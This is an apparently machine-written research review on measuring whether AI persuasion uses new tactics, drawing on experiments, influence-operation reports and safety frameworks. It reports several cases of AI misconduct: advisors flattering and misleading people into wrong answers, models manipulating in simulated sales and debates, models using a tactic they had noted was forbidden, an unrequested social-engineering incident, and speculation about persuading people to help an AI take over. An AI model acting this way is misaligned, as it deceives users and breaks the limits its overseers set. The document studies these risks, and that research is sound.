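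Catalogues also lose entries, usually the rare ones. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment Using Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) describes how the organisers of a 2020 competition in detecting propaganda merged the straw man and the red herring with whataboutism and dropped deliberate vagueness, because there were too few examples. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024) leaves out every tactic that made up less than 2% of the training examples, which reduced a list of 23 to 16. Leaving out rare tactics makes sense for a classifier, which needs many examples to learn from, but a new tactic would probably be rare at first and could be left out for the same reason.

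Lists of persuasion tactics can also grow, as Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) show in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, which traces one list from 18 tactics to 23 and then 25. They used it to label parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and social media posts in Russian. All 25 tactics are familiar, but annotators still found some hard to identify, especially tactics such as whataboutism, false equivalence and the straw man, partly because a reader has to remember what someone said earlier in the debate.

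Piskorski and colleagues also tested how well a deliberately simple classifier could identify the tactic in passages that contained at least one. Its average score across tactics was 0.19 for Bulgarian, 0.18 for Polish and 0.04 for Russian, where 1 is perfect. More advanced classifiers should do better, but a classifier's failure to find tactics in a text is only weak evidence that the text contains none.

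### Coding without a fixed list

The easiest remedy is an "other" label for passages that seem persuasive but fit no entry. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) extends Zeng and colleagues' catalogue with a similar label for sentences with no tactic, such as greetings and chit-chat. About half of the sentences in its donation conversations had no tactic label. But if friendly chat made people more generous, this label would hide the effect. An "other" label is useful only if it is separate from "no tactic" and someone reads the passages that receive it.

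A more thorough remedy is open coding, in which readers start without a list, describe in their own words what each passage does, and then group the descriptions. *Change My View?* (2026) automates much of this. A model described the tactics in each reply in one or two words, producing more than 1,700 phrases, and then grouped them. The researchers revised the groups and removed those with fewer than ten instances. This left ten categories, which the model used to label every reply again. The procedure is more open than a fixed catalogue, but a description of one or two words will usually be the name of a known tactic, and the cutoff could remove a tactic that appeared only nine times.

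Researchers could also cluster the unlabelled passages, which wouldn't require naming a tactic in advance. A program would turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group passages with similar numbers. People would read the groups that were most common in successful conversations. The main difficulty is that the program would probably group passages by topic, such as floods, rather than by tactic. A group that mixed flood appeals, car adverts and arguments about school uniforms would be more interesting, since its members are more likely to share a tactic.

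### Trust in wrong assistants

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people answer questions about science, logic, probability and general facts. The participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. The study used open coding on conversations in which models gave good or bad advice.

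The main result comes from the third of four experiments. In the first four conversations, the model advising the participant was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and confidently. The table shows how many participants accepted the wrong answer.

| | Advisor had been right | Advisor had been wrong |
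|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, they became wary of a model that had misled them. Without feedback, the model's record made no statistically significant difference, and nearly half of the participants gave up a correct answer on the advice of a model that had been wrong every time.

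To find out how the models persuaded people, Jones and colleagues read sample transcripts and drew up 50 codes. Two raters applied them to 141 conversations. The researchers dropped three codes the raters never used, kept those the raters applied consistently enough, and merged related ones. This left 25 codes in 14 categories. Four categories describe the person being persuaded. The other ten describe the persuader and include flattery, analogy, mathematics and false statements. GPT-5.5 then used the categories to label all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments.

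All ten of the persuader's categories are familiar. Flattery had the most consistent link with success. When a model flattered someone in its first message, the odds of the person accepting its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for features of the person's opening message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

Open coding only partly solved the problem of the closed catalogue. The raters had used 47 of the codes, but 22 of those did not make it into the final 14 categories. If a model had done something the raters had no shared way to describe, they would probably have coded it inconsistently, and the researchers would have dropped the code. The 14 categories then became a fixed list for GPT-5.5. The researchers developed them from conversations with models and warn that they may miss tactics used mainly by human persuaders.

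### Searching for the same words

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can still detect copied wording by searching for matches in a substitute collection of text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave models everyday writing tasks and compared the output with 10 terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in this text. The true share is probably higher, because the models had also trained on text outside this collection.

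Some of these matches are common phrases that anyone might write, so Aerni and colleagues made two comparisons. Models' news articles overlapped with the web almost twice as much when they covered events from before the end of the training data as when they covered later events, so memory must account for some of the matches. The researchers also checked human writing, and the typical text had no matches of this length. But the average for human film reviews, their example of argumentative writing, was above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised.

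Low overlap with existing text is weak evidence that a model's persuasion tactics are new. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Creativity Index to sequences of five to 12 words. These are far too short to capture a tactic like foot-in-the-door, which uses two requests that may be days apart.

Unusual wording is not a reliable sign of creativity. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in passages of fiction by people and models. The writers judged about 91% of the most unusually worded quarter not to be creative, including GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A quarter of the expressions that at least one writer found creative had more ordinary wording than average. The study covered fiction, but a persuasive message could also use strange words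 for an old tactic or plain words for a new one. Data attribution can detect similarities beyond shared words, but it doesn't yet reliably separate a tactic from its topic.

### Comparisons with text and with people

Comparing a model's writing with existing text shows what the model adds to material that anyone could hand out. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which propaganda articles by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as human propaganda on the same topics, so GPT-3 could replace a human writer but did not improve on one. The comparison is fairly clean because both sides were articles.

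Comparisons between a conversation and a static text, such as Akbulut and colleagues' comparison with fact cards, depend heavily on the text. Jones and colleagues compared conversations with a one-line hint, such as "The correct answer is: A". Among people who received feedback and whose source had been right until then, 67% accepted the wrong answer after a conversation and 25% after a hint. The hint gave no reasons, so the gap could come from the explanation, the conversation or both. Comparing the conversation with a leaflet of the same length and with the same facts would be a better test.

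Comparing a model with people shows whether it is unusually persuasive, but people and models differ in more than their tactics. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants ended up with the advisor's answer in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with another participant. Many of the human advisors did not know the subject. Even when defending the right answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. One told their partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Much of GPT-5's lead may have come from knowing more physics.

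Researchers can remove an advantage from the model and see how much of its lead remains, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they limited models to human length and speed. Partial limits are harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues slowed GPT-5's replies to about human speed, but its messages were still about four times as long, so length could explain some of its lead. But a strict limit may remove an unknown tactic along with the advantage.

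Teaching people to copy a model tests whether its ability can be explained and taught. If trained people do as well as the model, the ability is a tactic that others can learn, but if they do worse, the reason is unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues' coached debaters made 54% more factual claims than before without becoming significantly more persuasive. But that increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, compared with the models' total of about 37, so the debaters may have learned the right tactic but been unable to type fast enough to use it.

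### Agreement between labellers

Labels are useful only if different labellers would choose the same ones. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people will sometimes agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.5. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale but can handle more than two labellers.

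Agreement varies widely between tasks. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) reports how closely three annotators matched the final labels. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two people rated how manipulative conversations were, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

| Task | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Label propaganda tactics in memes | *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* | α from 0.56 to 0.91 |
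| Rate how manipulative a conversation is | *The Hidden Puppet Master* | α = 0.61 |
| Label 14 categories in advice conversations | Jones and colleagues | κ from 0.36 to 0.86 |
| Label 41 tactics in charity conversations (models only) | *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* | κ from 0.38 to 0.54 |
| Choose the more persuasive of two arguments | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | α = 0.12 |

The figures for memes may overstate how well the annotators did, since the final labels were based on their own work. People agreed least on which argument was more persuasive. Two people made the same choice only 56% of the time, so readers' opinions of a message are a poor substitute for measuring whether it changed anyone's mind. Noels and colleagues likewise separate direct outcomes, such as a changed belief, from indirect signs like these ratings.

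Rare behaviour is also hard to label reliably. The two raters in the trust study agreed in 96% of conversations on whether the advisor had given in, but κ was only 0.48 because advisors seldom gave in, so the raters would have agreed on most conversations by chance. A new tactic would probably be rare too, so labellers could agree on nearly every conversation and still be unreliable on the few that contain it.

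Models are cheaper labellers than people, but they also disagree with each other. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, three models gave the same label to only 34.1% of the persuaders' lines. An expert approved 84 of 100 labels from one of the models, but was checking its answers rather than labelling the lines independently. Most of the errors confused similar tactics, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. The researchers had already cut their list from 45 tactics to 41 because some were hard to tell apart.

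Using one model to evaluate another also risks circularity. Chen and colleagues labelled persuasive replies with GPT-5.1 because it was not one of the eight models they were testing. This stops a model's own habits from affecting both the labels and the results, but it does not make GPT-5.1's criteria for identifying persuasion independent, since it and the tested models probably learned the names of tactics from much the same public text.

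### Rankings that change with the task

Results from one setting may not hold in another, even when the measurements are reliable. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six simulated environments. They varied the instructions, the incentives and how hard it was to succeed honestly. The table covers the first five environments.

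| Environment | Measure of manipulation | Factor with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over tokens | Overstating what the tokens are worth to the model | Incentives |
| Debate | Moving a panel of model jurors towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Shared village fund | Keeping tokens instead of contributing | Instructions |
| Sales | Giving a buyer misleading or false answers | Difficulty |
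| Hiring committee | Rating a favoured candidate too highly | Difficulty |

Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each environment by how much they manipulated when the instructions permitted it. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

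The individual correlations are very uncertain because each compares only six models. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none was above 0.55. The average correlation is more informative and makes a strong common ranking unlikely, though a weak one is still possible. The environments also measure different things. A model can keep its tokens without persuading anyone, whereas success in the debates depends on jurors changing their minds.

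Zaman and colleagues used the sixth environment to test a prediction from the first five, that the instructions would matter more than the difficulty. Models sorted an email inbox under a hidden instruction to suppress messages on one topic. The prediction held. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never suppressed the messages, even when explicitly allowed to.

None of the environments included people. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests cannot fully measure manipulation, because manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view. It is safer to look for new tactics in several settings, since a model that writes only familiar sales pitches might behave differently in a negotiation.

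### A worked example with invented numbers

A single experiment could combine several of these tests. Suppose researchers randomly divide people into five groups and ask them to donate to a flooded town. The researchers have compiled a handbook of every documented tactic they can find and a sheet of facts about the flood. The percentages below are invented.

| What happens before the request | Share who donate (invented) |
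|---|---|
| Control: a conversation about something else | 10% |
| A leaflet based on the fact sheet | 14% |
| A conversation with a person who has the handbook and facts | 17% |
| A conversation with a model limited to the handbook and facts | 22% |
| A conversation with an unrestricted model | 25% |

The unrestricted model outperforms the leaflet by 11 points, which is its uplift over text. Of these, 3 points are the person's lead over the leaflet, which measures what conversation and a choice of tactics add when a human provides them. Another 5 points are the limited model's lead over the person. Both have the same tactics and facts, so this difference measures delivery, which includes speed, patience and skill in choosing what to say.

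The last 3 points, between the limited and the unrestricted model, may reflect novelty. But the handbook may have missed a documented tactic, the unrestricted model may have used more facts, or the restrictions may have made the limited model sound stilted. Researchers could add a group that talks to a model free to use any tactic but held to the limited model's length, speed and number of claims. If 23% of this group donated, volume and speed would account for 2 of the 3 points, leaving 1 unexplained.

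Detecting such small differences requires large groups. With 1,000 people in each, the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be about 3.7 points either way. Researchers would need around 3,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Limiting a model to a handbook is also difficult. In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, some models noted that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. Researchers could have another model block any message that goes beyond the handbook, but this checker would have the usual weaknesses of a catalogue labeller and might let through a new tactic that resembled an old one. The restricted and unrestricted models would then both be using the new tactic, and the gap between them would understate the novelty. No published experiment appears to have included all five groups.

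### What would count as an undocumented tactic

A gap in donations can suggest that a model is using a new tactic, but it isn't enough to identify the tactic. Researchers would have to describe the suspected tactic clearly enough for other people to look for it and try it. To count as new, it would have to be missing from the catalogues and from every corpus that researchers can search. They should search for examples as well as descriptions, and by meaning as well as exact words. For a closed model, a search of public corpora can't prove that the tactic is new, because it might be in private training data. Researchers should also ask fundraisers and salespeople, who may know tactics that nobody has written down.

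The tactic would also have to work on people in a preregistered replication, a new experiment whose hypothesis and analysis the researchers publish before collecting data. They would randomly assign persuaders to use or avoid the tactic, with new participants and on several topics. Replication matters because testing many possible tactics produces false leads. If researchers tested each of the 1,700 phrases in *Change My View?* at the usual 5% threshold, about 85 would appear to affect persuasion even if none did.

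Finally, messages with and without the tactic should have the same length, number of factual claims and delay, so that volume and speed can't explain the effect. This is the most important check for political conversations, because the number of claims could account for most of the models' lead over skilled people.

The evidence would be stronger still if people could get the same effect by following the written description, since that would separate the tactic from the model's general skill. But this can't be a requirement, because a tactic might depend on recalling every detail of a long conversation, which a model can do and a person can't.

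### Redescribing new tactics as old ones

A sceptic could object that no tactic will ever pass, because any message can be described as an example of something known. This is easiest with broad categories. *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (Ji, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) sorts arguments into four types: causal, empirical, emotional and moral. It is hard to imagine a persuasive message that fits none of them. Even the earlier example of a flood appeal that raises more money by mentioning the colour of the water would count as emotional, and arguably as empirical.

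Labeling a tactic after the fact may explain very little. Consistency is a common explanation for foot-in-the-door, but someone who knew only that people like to be consistent would probably not have predicted the results of the safe-driving sign experiment. The useful test is whether the earlier description would have let a competent person produce the tactic, or at least predict that it would work.

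Researchers can test this by telling experienced fundraisers to use vivid storytelling, without mentioning the colour of the water, and comparing the donations their appeals bring in. They could also show the fundraisers pairs of appeals and ask which raised more. If the fundraisers did well at both, the supposed discovery would be an old tactic in new wording. If they did no better than people who had never heard of vivid storytelling, the old label would be of little use.

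People can still argue over whether a more precise version of an old tactic is a new one, so researchers should choose the catalogue of tactics and its level of detail before they see the results. For someone trying to resist a tactic, whether it counts as new matters less than whether the old description helps them notice it.

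## What the production of public tactics adds to harm

A model that uses only old tactics can still do harm, but people could do harm with those tactics before the model existed. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing texts and tools. If a swindler could have run the same scam with a sales manual and a telephone, the model's marginal risk is small, even if the scam is cruel.

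### The case that models add little

Anyone can learn manipulation tactics from library books. Jones and Bergen note that advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long refined persuasion. They suggest that models might have almost no effect, either because they cannot improve on the best human messages or because both sides of an argument will use them and the effects will cancel out. The first reason has weakened since they wrote this in 2024, because models have begun to beat experts at persuasion in typed conversations.

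More recent versions of the argument focus on attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the easy part, getting their attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. On this account, competent persuasive writing was already plentiful and most campaigns lacked an audience, so a model that restates a handbook gives them more of the writing they already had.

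*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. If a chatbot in a similar campaign moved the people who replied by 12.9 points, as models did in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average change across everyone texted would be 0.22 points. Human canvassers moved people by 7.3 points in those experiments, so with the same response rate their average would be 0.12 points. A campaign would gain more by doubling its human canvassers' response rate than by replacing them with a model.

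### What a model adds without a new tactic

The usual reply is that a model changes the cost and speed of persuasion, even if the tactics stay the same. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. A million dollars would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters with a model, instead of 10,000. The saving is fairly modest because the estimate includes the price of reaching people, which a model does little to reduce.

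Low costs may matter more for people who could not previously afford a campaign. Jones and Bergen cite a 2023 prediction that cheap text would draw in new actors, including companies that sell propaganda as a service. They also cite psychological research in which people found a claim more believable simply because they had encountered it before. A propagandist who can afford to repeat a claim many more times might therefore benefit even if no single message is more persuasive.

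Speed has stronger experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters matched models only when the models had to write at human speed and length. A handbook cannot supply that speed or answer a reader's objections.

People may also respond differently to a machine than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, which argued against the participant's opinion on questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They may have seen little point in arguing, since participants in pilot studies had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many explained that it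 cannot really hold an opinion.

Boissin and colleagues found no such difference, but they compared an AI with a supposed human expert, and people may be as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine.

Tailoring is a weaker reply, since personal details about the reader added very little in the large political experiments.

The attention problem also affects some persuaders much more than others. A response rate of 1.7% is poor for a political campaign, which needs many thousands of votes, but it might be plenty for a fraudster, who can make a living from a few victims. Opposing messages are also less likely to cancel out in scams, because the victim usually hears only one side.

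A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to compete for its users' attention, because they start the conversations. Jones and Bergen worry that people could come to trust such systems and defer to them while the companies sell control over the systems' biases to advertisers. This would give advertisers influence over an adviser that keeps answering follow-up questions, which they could not get by buying space next to a search result.

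### Influence operations that used ChatGPT

Reports on propaganda campaigns offer some evidence of what models add in practice. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on October 8, 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appear to have controlled a supposed research platform, the Social Research Center, through a fictional leader named Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published material.

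The operators also spread fakes. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes an audio clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. In Peru, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts that, after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

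The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, including one outlet with almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. Content with a low rating stays on one or a few platforms, while content with a higher rating has drawn the attention of established media or public figures. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports the ratings from the company's first report on such campaigns. The table adds some from 2026, including one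 that the Council on Foreign Relations reports for a pro-Russian think tank. The separate rating for the Iranian comments comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

| Campaign | Source | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel (May 2024) | Dark Reading | 2 at most |
| Chinese campaigns, one of them about US data centres (June 2026) | CyberScoop | 1 and 2 |
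| Pro-Russian think tank (August 2026) | Council on Foreign Relations | Low end of 3 |
| Iranian comments (October 2026) | Bot Mutiny | 2 |
| Iranian articles (October 2026) | CyberScoop | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America (October 2026) | CyberScoop | 5 |

The table is weak evidence that models made propaganda more powerful between 2024 and 2026. The Russian operators, who received the highest rating, used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work. The Peruvian hoax depended on the name of a real education authority, and borrowing an authority's credibility is one of the oldest tactics in the catalogues. OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

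The Iranian campaign is better evidence of a model's contribution. The same people used the same tool to write articles and comments, but only the articles spread widely, because the outlets that published them already had readers. This supports the argument that reach matters more than wording. But the wording also helped the operators get that reach. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Fluent writing in a foreign language can therefore widen a propagandist's audience even without a new tactic.

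Even this gain is hard to measure. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without staff review, and many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

The ratings also measure spread rather than persuasion. A denial from the Bolivian government is evidence that officials noticed the water rumour, but not of how many people believed it. The operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their reports of success are unreliable.

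OpenAI's record can also miss operations, since the company can investigate only people who use its products. Linvill said that using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get the Russians caught. More careful operators, or those who run open models on their own computers, would not appear in these reports.

### The missing effects

Tadepalli's essay, published in November 2026, asks why such persuasive models have had so little visible influence on politics. He first looks at the midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly. He argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

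This is weak evidence about the ability that the experiments measured, because a viewer cannot argue with an AI-generated advert any more than with other adverts. We also cannot tell from the election result how Republicans would have done without the adverts. They might have lost by more. A four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect from the adverts.

Tadepalli's example of text-message canvassing is closer to the experiments. He reports that few people replied, but that 10% to 20% of those who did stayed engaged for an hour or more. These 170 to 340 voters in every 100,000 spent far longer with the chatbot than participants in most experiments did. It is unknown how many of them changed their votes.

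His third example, foreign influence operations, is weaker. He calls them "hilariously" ineffective and cites OpenAI's first report, in which no operation scored above 2. The October 2026 report, published a month before his essay, included ratings of 4 and 5. He would still be right that persuasive AI writing does not explain the Russian campaign's success.

His explanation for the gap between experiments and politics is more convincing than some of his evidence for it. Participants in an experiment agree to read long messages, and people willing to take part may not hold their opinions very strongly. Outside the laboratory, a canvasser first has to persuade people to stay at the door and talk.

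Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and capturing the attention of large audiences, and ranks current models between an average person and an average professional. The experiments suggest a higher rank, but Linch gives more weight to the weak effects outside experiments. In the charity experiment, Claude raised about three times as much as professional canvassers, but Linch objects that people were giving away fractions of a pound and might behave differently with larger sums.

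One field experiment suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich covertly posted GPT-4o's replies on ChangeMyView, and the model's accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98% of real users did. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rating forum-style arguments placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, since raters can admire an argument that would not change anyone's mind. Even so, the model seems to have done at least as well with people who did not know they were in an experiment.

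The Zurich accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. False testimony is a documented tactic, but a person using it in hundreds of threads would have to invent and remember hundreds of life stories. A model can produce a suitable one for each thread in seconds.

Users of ChangeMyView had already invited counterarguments, so the researchers did not have to win their attention. The forum result, the laboratory results and the failure of text canvassing are therefore compatible. Models may keep their advantage where people are already willing to listen but lose much of it where they are not.

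Small effects on whole populations would also be very hard to detect. A campaign could test for them by randomly assigning voters to a chatbot, a human canvasser or no contact, and comparing everyone in each group, including those who never replied. If voters' ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, an invented but plausible figure, the campaign would need roughly 290,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.22-point effect in the earlier example. No one could detect an effect that small from election results, and it wouldn't matter in most elections, though it might decide a very close one.

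The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the subject for two years. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It also reports that, outside experiments, state-linked actors have recently used AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers at Western companies, extremist groups have used it to expand their recruitment, and influence operations have used it to produce content quickly in many languages. AISI's own testing in summer 2026 also included an incident of social engineering (manipulating people to get around security) that nobody had requested.

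In these cases, people used language models for kinds of crimes and campaigns that already existed. The reply to the marginal-risk argument predicts this kind of harm. But AISI cautions that such examples do not show how effective the influence was or why it worked. They also do not show how many of the fake applicants or recruiters would have managed without a model.

Some people who accept that current effects are small still expect large ones later. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks today's models are well within the human range of persuasiveness but could soon exceed the best human persuaders. Linch worries that such models might talk people into helping an AI take over, or spread false beliefs while society is adapting to very capable machines. If a future model could also capture attention better than people can, the limited reach of today's models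 would be little reason to expect its effects to be small.

### Thresholds set by developers

Developers and regulators need to decide when a model's ability to persuade becomes dangerous enough to act on. They could base this threshold on whether the tactics are new, how strongly the model persuades, how many people it affects, or how much harm results.

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to track severe risks from its models. Persuasion was one of four categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, each rated on a scale from low to critical. A model would rate critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. This rating depends on how persuasive a model is, so a model could in principle reach it using only public tactics.

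OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. In its announcement, it said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse like the one behind the October report. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

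The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a risk must meet to be tracked under the revised framework: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion could fail to meet several of these, because its effects are hard to measure outside experiments and people can change their minds back.

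OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies its novelty criterion to outcomes rather than tactics. An outcome counts as "net new" if people could not have achieved it with existing tools at the same scale or cost. A fraud that uses a tactic from 1937 could therefore meet the criterion if it would have been unaffordable without a model. However, the framework no longer tracks persuasion as a category, so it sets no capability threshold for it.

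Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026. On September 1, the company still applied the framework in *Path to Astra* and linked to the April 2025 update.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". It is based on strength, scale and outcome, not on whether the tactics are new. Because the harm must be "additional", the threshold concerns marginal risk and excludes harm that would have happened anyway.

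A developer cannot check this threshold just by counting manipulative tactics, because the count predicted success poorly in DeepMind's own tests. Experiments can measure changes in belief and behaviour directly, but severe harm at scale also depends on reach, for which there is much less evidence.

Anthropic set no threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of these frameworks. It acknowledged the risk but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about it.

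### Rules in the European Union

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if they meet two conditions. The first is that the system has the aim or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The second is that it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty.

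The ban therefore depends on the kind of tactic and the outcome, not on whether the tactic is new or how many people it harms. A health chatbot that invents evidence to talk one patient out of cancer treatment could break it with a tactic that every catalogue lists. A false deadline in a flood appeal probably would not, because losing a few pounds is too small a loss to count as significant harm. An honest case made with many facts probably would not either, however persuasive it was. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

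The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with other parts of the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or important decision-makers. The means it lists are all familiar ones, namely persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. It sets no numerical limit, so each developer must define how much risk it will accept.

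| Rule | What the threshold depends on | Could a model cross it using only public tactics? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Strength | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No threshold for persuasion | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Strength, scale and outcome | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No threshold for persuasion | – |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Kind of tactic and outcome | Yes |
| Code of Practice, July 2025 | Strength, and the number or importance of the people targeted | Yes |

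OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it has to assess manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

Some of these rules do not fit the campaigns that OpenAI uncovered well. DeepMind's threshold concerns people whose beliefs change while they interact with a model, but the readers of the Iranian articles never talked to ChatGPT. They read a polished article in an outlet they already followed. Article 5 applies to AI systems that use manipulative tactics on people, and how it would treat a person who writes a fake document with ChatGPT and emails it to a school is less clear. The Code's description is broad enough to include both cases, but the developer still has to work out how much of the harm came from the model.
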